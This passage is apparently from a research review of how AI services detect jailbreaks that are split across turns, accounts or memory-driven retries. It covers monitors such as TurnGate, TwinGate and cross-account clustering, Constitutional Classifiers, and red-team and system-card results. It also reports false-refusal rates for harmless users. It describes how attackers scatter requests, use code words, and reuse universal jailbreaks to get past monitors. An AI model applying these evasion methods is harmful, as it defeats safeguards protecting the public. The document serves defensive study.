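| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% |

Llama Guard missed almost every attack despite having access to the whole conversation, so a monitor needs both the history and the ability to recognize how the pieces of an attack fit together. Reinforcement learning more than halved the share of attacks missed and barely changed the number of harmless conversations interrupted.

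TurnGate still interrupted about one harmless conversation in six. These conversations deliberately resembled the harmful ones, so the rate should be much lower in ordinary use, but the test doesn't show how low. The monitor was also less effective against an attacker who could try again after a block. The attack success rate was 26% after one round of up to five attempts and nearly 68% after five rounds. Against the best-performing alternative, it reached about 77%.

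*THRD* (2026) describes a monitor that needs no training. It checks for signs that the subject is becoming more sensitive or that earlier turns are building towards a harmful aim. It also assesses each answer after delivery and uses the result to judge the next turn. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that compares two explanations of a conversation before choosing how to respond. The model had the lowest attack success rate on six of the seven attack methods tested.

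### Linking requests without knowing who sent them

An attacker can spread requests across several conversations. Sun, Li and colleagues designed TwinGate for this problem (*TwinGate*, 2026). It puts all requests to a service in one store and links them entirely by their content, without using account names, network addresses or other user data.

The parts of a harmful task may be about different subjects, so ordinary embeddings can place them far apart. In the pizza example, an ordinary embedding would place a question about oven temperatures near other questions about ovens, not near one about tomato sauce. Sun and colleagues therefore trained an encoder (a model that produces embeddings) to place requests with the same harmful aim close together.

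For a harmful request i, let P(i) be the other requests in the training batch that serve the same aim, and let zᵢ be the embedding of i. Training reduces

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/T) ],

where p runs over P(i), j runs over every other request in the batch, and T is a constant that controls how sharply the formula distinguishes near from far. The loss falls when requests with the same aim move closer to i and all others move away. Harmless requests appear only in the sum over j, so training pushes them away from harmful ones but never pulls them together.

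Harmless questions can still end up close to one another, especially if many people ask the same thing. TwinGate therefore uses a second, unmodified encoder to check whether a new request means almost the same as an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the trained encoder places it close enough to any earlier request.

In tests on aims that were not in its training data, TwinGate caught over 76% of harmful aims while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. An existing monitor that reads a window of recent requests blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. TwinGate could handle over 1,700 requests per second on four GPUs.

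In the 76% figure, an aim counts as caught if TwinGate blocks at least one of the requests that serve it. The attacker may already have received other parts of the answer. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, after about 1.65 answers. Waiting until a request matched three earlier ones delayed the first block to request 4.11 and reduced the share of aims caught from 77% to 51%. Acting on a single match therefore protects better, but one misleading match is then enough to block someone.

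Storage limits how far back the monitor can search. One GPU with 40 GB of memory can hold about 6 million requests, or about an hour of traffic for a service receiving 1,700 per second. Sun and colleagues found that TwinGate could merge similar entries, reducing their number to a quarter, with little loss of performance.

### Clustering across accounts

A monitor can also combine evidence about individual accounts without any assumption about who controls them. In a case Anthropic reported in 2025, attackers used its coding agent against about thirty targets and divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

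Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for such connections while the service is running:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion from 0 to 1, using only its own conversation.
2. An encoder produces an embedding of the conversation, and the system adds it to the nearest group of similar ones, or starts a new group if none is close.
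3. If the request is suspicious enough, or moderate suspicion has accumulated from several sessions in the group, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they form part of an attack.

Comparing a request with a summary of each group takes much less computation than comparing it with every past conversation. The language model reads only a few cases, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor.

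Brown and colleagues split cyberattacks across accounts and hid them in traffic from coding agents and web chats. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor, which links accounts, caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-refusal rate. With only 10 harmless conversations per harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87%, but false refusals rose to between 2.4% and 3.1%. The benefit of linking accounts was fairly modest in these tests, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

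Six red teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, which also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People refining a jailbreak reused variants of it across sessions and accounts, and the monitor flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated. An automated attack that reuses entries from its memory might produce a similar pattern of related attempts.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect for attacks that remember earlier attempts. The main tests of TwinGate, TurnGate and the clustering monitor used attacks that split a harmful task into parts. Detecting those is a different problem from recognizing that MemoAttack has tried the same approach on twenty subjects.

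### Why most alarms can be false

Even when a monitor is accurate, most of the requests it flags can be harmless if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. Its monitor detects 90% of the attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Each day it flags 90 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

The table shows what happens if the false-alarm rate falls while the monitor still detects 90% of attacks:

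| False-alarm rate | Correct flags per day | False flags per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Detecting every attack would help much less, because with 100 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, still only 9% of flags would be correct. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, cite Axelsson's 2000 paper on computer intrusion detection for the general point that detection quality depends on how common attacks are.

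By this measure, the published false-alarm rates are high. TwinGate's reported upper limit of 0.2% would mean up to 2,000 wrongly blocked requests in a million. The clustering monitor's test rate of 1.47% would affect 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. These figures don't show which monitor is better, because one counts requests and the other conversations, and the test traffic was different.

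A second check can make a monitor that raises many false flags useful. In the first example, suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags and rejects 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 89% are right. A service that instead closed accounts automatically after the first flag would mostly punish innocent people. The clustering monitor is similar, with a first stage that takes little compute and a more careful second one. But a second check takes time, and it helps this much only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

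### Identity, permission and their costs

Sun, who also led the work on TwinGate, reached a less favourable conclusion in the later paper with Zhao and colleagues. They found that the text of requests alone isn't enough to identify who is behind a series of them, and that once attackers could retry, no policy they tested combined good protection with few false refusals. The tests used constructed traffic, so they don't show how often this problem occurs in practice.

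They suggest two general remedies. A service could get better evidence about which requests come from the same person, or it could limit what people can do with the answers.

For better evidence, a service might verify identities, require payment or consider an account's reputation. If every new account takes money or effort to set up, an attacker can't start again as easily. Stateful Detection was meant to create the same obstacle in 2019. However, these checks also exclude people without the right documents or a bank card. Others may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about an illness or an abusive partner. Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce this problem by letting users prove, for instance, that they have only one account without revealing who they are.

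*Scoped authorization* gives particular users permission for particular uses. A security company might get detailed help with testing its own systems, while other users get only general explanations. The service can then judge a request partly by the user's permissions, instead of inferring their intentions from the wording. It can also restrict an AI agent's tools or run its code in an isolated environment, so a harmful answer has less effect. But someone has to decide who gets permission, and a large company will probably find it easier to qualify than a student or an independent researcher.

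Defences that link requests also have to store some record of them. In 2019, Chen and colleagues warned that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks, and partly for this reason their detector keeps embeddings instead of full images. TwinGate also searches embeddings. The clustering monitor needs the text of conversations, which reveals more, because its second stage reads the suspicious ones. Keeping data for a shorter time protects users better but leaves the monitor with less data to compare.

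Monitors that link different people's requests can also treat someone unfairly because of what strangers have asked. A monitor could refuse a cook's innocent question about ovens because other people's earlier questions about dough and sauce made it look like part of a plan. If TwinGate wrongly blocks that question, it will also block the next person who asks almost the same thing. Users can't easily challenge such a refusal because the evidence is other people's private requests.

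## Safeguards in deployed services and how they are tested

Commercial services rarely rely on monitoring alone. A provider can also train its model to refuse harmful requests, screen prompts and responses with classifiers, restrict accounts, and fix weaknesses after someone finds them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI calls this approach defence in depth, meaning if one layer fails, another may still prevent the harm or alert the company.

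### How each layer affects an attack that learns

Safety training makes each jailbreak attempt less likely to succeed, and classifiers that screen prompts and responses can block some of the attempts that would still succeed. Suppose a model complies with 5% of attempts and a classifier misses 10% of the resulting harmful answers. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 80 attempts falls from 98% without the classifier to 33% with it.

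A second layer helps less if the same prompts fool both layers. For this reason, OpenAI trained its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A second layer also helps less against an attack that keeps a record of earlier attempts, because once the attack finds an approach that gets past both layers, it can try that approach first on the next request.

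Account enforcement limits how many attempts an attacker can make. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review, restrict or ban it. In the example, closing the account after 20 attempts would cut the attacker's chance of success to about 10%. But a ban doesn't erase the attack memory, which is stored on the attacker's computer and will work just as well from a new account.

Providers can also limit what an account can get even when nothing has gone wrong. By default, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of a software flaw. With Daybreak Blue, an access program for verified security workers, it completed 92%. This scoped authorization gives attackers a reason to steal a trusted account. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model and requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on stronger account security.

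Some of these measures also change the feedback an attacker gets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for higher-risk accounts, in which the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. An attack that learned on an ordinary account would face a somewhat different target there. Anthropic says that requests detected by Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the attacker can't tell which model answered, the attack may store lessons about the wrong model.

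Bug bounties, which pay people to report weaknesses, and quick fixes reduce how long an attack can use what it has learned. OpenAI says it has a team available around the clock to respond to new jailbreaks. If a weakness isn't fixed, what attackers have learned about it can stay useful for a long time. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

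### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are the best documented in a commercial service, although its own researchers wrote both main papers about them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow the model to explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

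A language model then writes example prompts and answers for each rule, and the researchers vary them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. They use these examples to train one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The response classifier updates its score after each word fragment, so it can stop an answer partway through. If a new danger emerges, the developer can change the rules and generate new training data.

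Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on *universal jailbreaks*, single approaches that work on nearly every forbidden question in a field. These are the most useful entries an attack memory could hold. The researchers invited 405 people to look for one and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

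However, this version of the system refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the earlier version, not on the one with the low refusal rate.

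In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested both properties in one system. They had found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer text, or have the model answer in code words that looked harmless to a classifier reading only the response. Their *exchange classifier* reads the prompt and response together, which makes both tricks harder.

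Reading everything this way is expensive, so the final system uses two stages. The first is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the protected model computes anyway while writing its answer:

p = σ(w·a + b).

Here a is the list of those internal numbers, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The probe takes almost no compute. The system smooths its scores over successive word fragments so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

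If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Red teamers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. The table counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's:

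| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without probe | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is very large. The refusal rate is also low, at 0.05% of queries, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the oldest system in their table already refused only 0.073%.

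The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The protected model, the questions and the bounty terms also changed between some of the tests.

Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, and the final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. They don't describe the tools, so it is unclear whether these kept a memory of earlier attempts. The footnote shows that a bounty program can miss attacks that better-equipped people would find.

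Human red teaming has the advantage of already testing defences against attackers who learn. People remember what worked and build on it, though much more slowly than software could.

### Why old prompts are a weak test

Developers report further tests in *system cards*, documents they publish alongside new models. The figures are the developers' own claims unless an outside group ran the test. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, with the service's classifiers turned off. The table shows the share of prompts that each model refused:

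| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

These large differences may overstate the gap in robustness, because attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on an unrelated 10% of all possible prompts. If a test contains only prompts that beat the first model, the first will refuse none of them and the second will refuse 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected the older models to score low for this reason.

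Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce Astra's training data. This makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognize one attacker's style. But none of the prompts could change in response to Astra's refusals. A fixed test like this can show that a developer has repaired known weaknesses, but it doesn't search for the remaining ones as an adaptive attacker would. Recent work on adaptive evaluation, including *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), generally finds that stronger attacks adapted to a defence can get past it even if it looked effective in earlier tests.

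### What developers report about adaptive attacks

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that change their approach during a conversation. It reports how often the model gave no unsafe help in any attempt within a given budget, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. Astra did better than earlier models, but OpenAI shows the results only in a graph. OpenAI doesn't say whether the attackers kept anything from one attempt to the next. If they didn't, the test is better evidence about attacks like PAIR than about MemoAttack.

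In other tests, OpenAI did reuse earlier discoveries, trying old jailbreaks and systematic variations of them on the complete service. It found no important loss of protection. It also used automated testing to search for new methods, and one part of this took about 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack, or about 23 years on a single GPU. The testers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which should make weaknesses easier to find. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI says it has introduced measures against them.

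Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Unlike ordinary users, they were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI says its long-standing relationships with such companies let testers refine their methods from one model to the next. The testers therefore carried knowledge forward themselves, whether or not their software stored any.

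Anthropic has also published results for an attack that uses reinforcement learning. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the attack's success rates over 200 attempts. Such an attack can improve between attempts, but it would normally store what it learns in the attacker model's weights. In its later card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, Anthropic says it has updated its threat monitoring to keep its tests of long conversations in line with how attackers behave. Neither claim shows how well a Claude model would hold up against an attack that uses a strategy library or a graph.

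### Independent tests

Outside testers have had mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. This shows that skilled people could get past the full set of safeguards on a recent commercial model, though it doesn't show that the same approach would work on Astra.

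Protection can also vary greatly between subjects within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, a red teamer describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The speaker attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting a few high-risk areas. An attack success rate averaged over many subjects could hide this gap.

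*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares companies by estimating how much an attacker would need to spend to jailbreak each model reliably. FAR.AI tested four models under the same conditions in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% to 10.3% of the biology prompts in OpenAI's fixed test, but OpenAI had turned off its classifiers. FAR.AI was testing the safeguards, so much of this model's protection may come from them, although the two results aren't directly comparable because the attacks were different.

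Stronger safeguards can also block honest users' requests. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI published the results. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did not allow 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test of a defence against an attacker with a memory would fix these conditions in advance: what the memory contains at the start, how many attempts the attacker gets, who judges success, how many harmless requests the defence may refuse, and how long the developer has to repair the defence. Testers who chose any of these after seeing the results could make either the attack or the defence look better.

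The attack should be run three times, starting with an empty memory, a memory built on an undefended model, and a memory built on the defended service. The second run matters because false feedback from the defence can't corrupt that memory. Each run also needs a matching run with the memory removed. The test shouldn't reuse practice requests, even in slightly different words.

The budget should include the attempts that filled the memory and the number of accounts the attacker may open. Testers should report results at several budgets, including small ones, where memory helps most. They also need enough requests for the attack to learn, and the 50 common in this literature are probably too few. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of automated attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.

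The final judge should be separate from the one that guides the attack, and it should score how useful the answer is. Souly and colleagues observed that jailbroken answers lose quality, and this loss can be large. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a jailbreak, but only 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks.

A draft standard from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could help testers compare the jailbreaks that still succeed. The draft, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, rates a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The capability rating matters most, since a jailbreak is of little use if it provides nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.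 The Forum is still collecting comments and advises against relying on the ratings yet.

The limit on false refusals prevents a defence from scoring well by refusing nearly everything. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the classifiers in their first comparison to refuse 0.1% of the real requests in WildChat. A fair test would add a separate limit for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, where false refusals are more likely. The defence would have to stay within both limits after every repair.

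To test repairs, the developer would first leave the defence unchanged while the attack filled its memory. The developer would then have a fixed time, perhaps a day or a week, to respond using only its own monitoring and user reports, because a complete list of successful attacks would make the repair unrealistically easy. The attack would then resume with its old memory, alongside a copy with an empty memory. If the original needed at least as many attempts as the copy, the repair would have made the old memory useless.

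How soon a developer makes the repair could determine whether building a memory is worthwhile for the attacker. MemoAttack needed about 47 requests before its memory had saved as much effort as filling it took. If a developer made that memory useless after 30 requests, the attacker would have done better without it.
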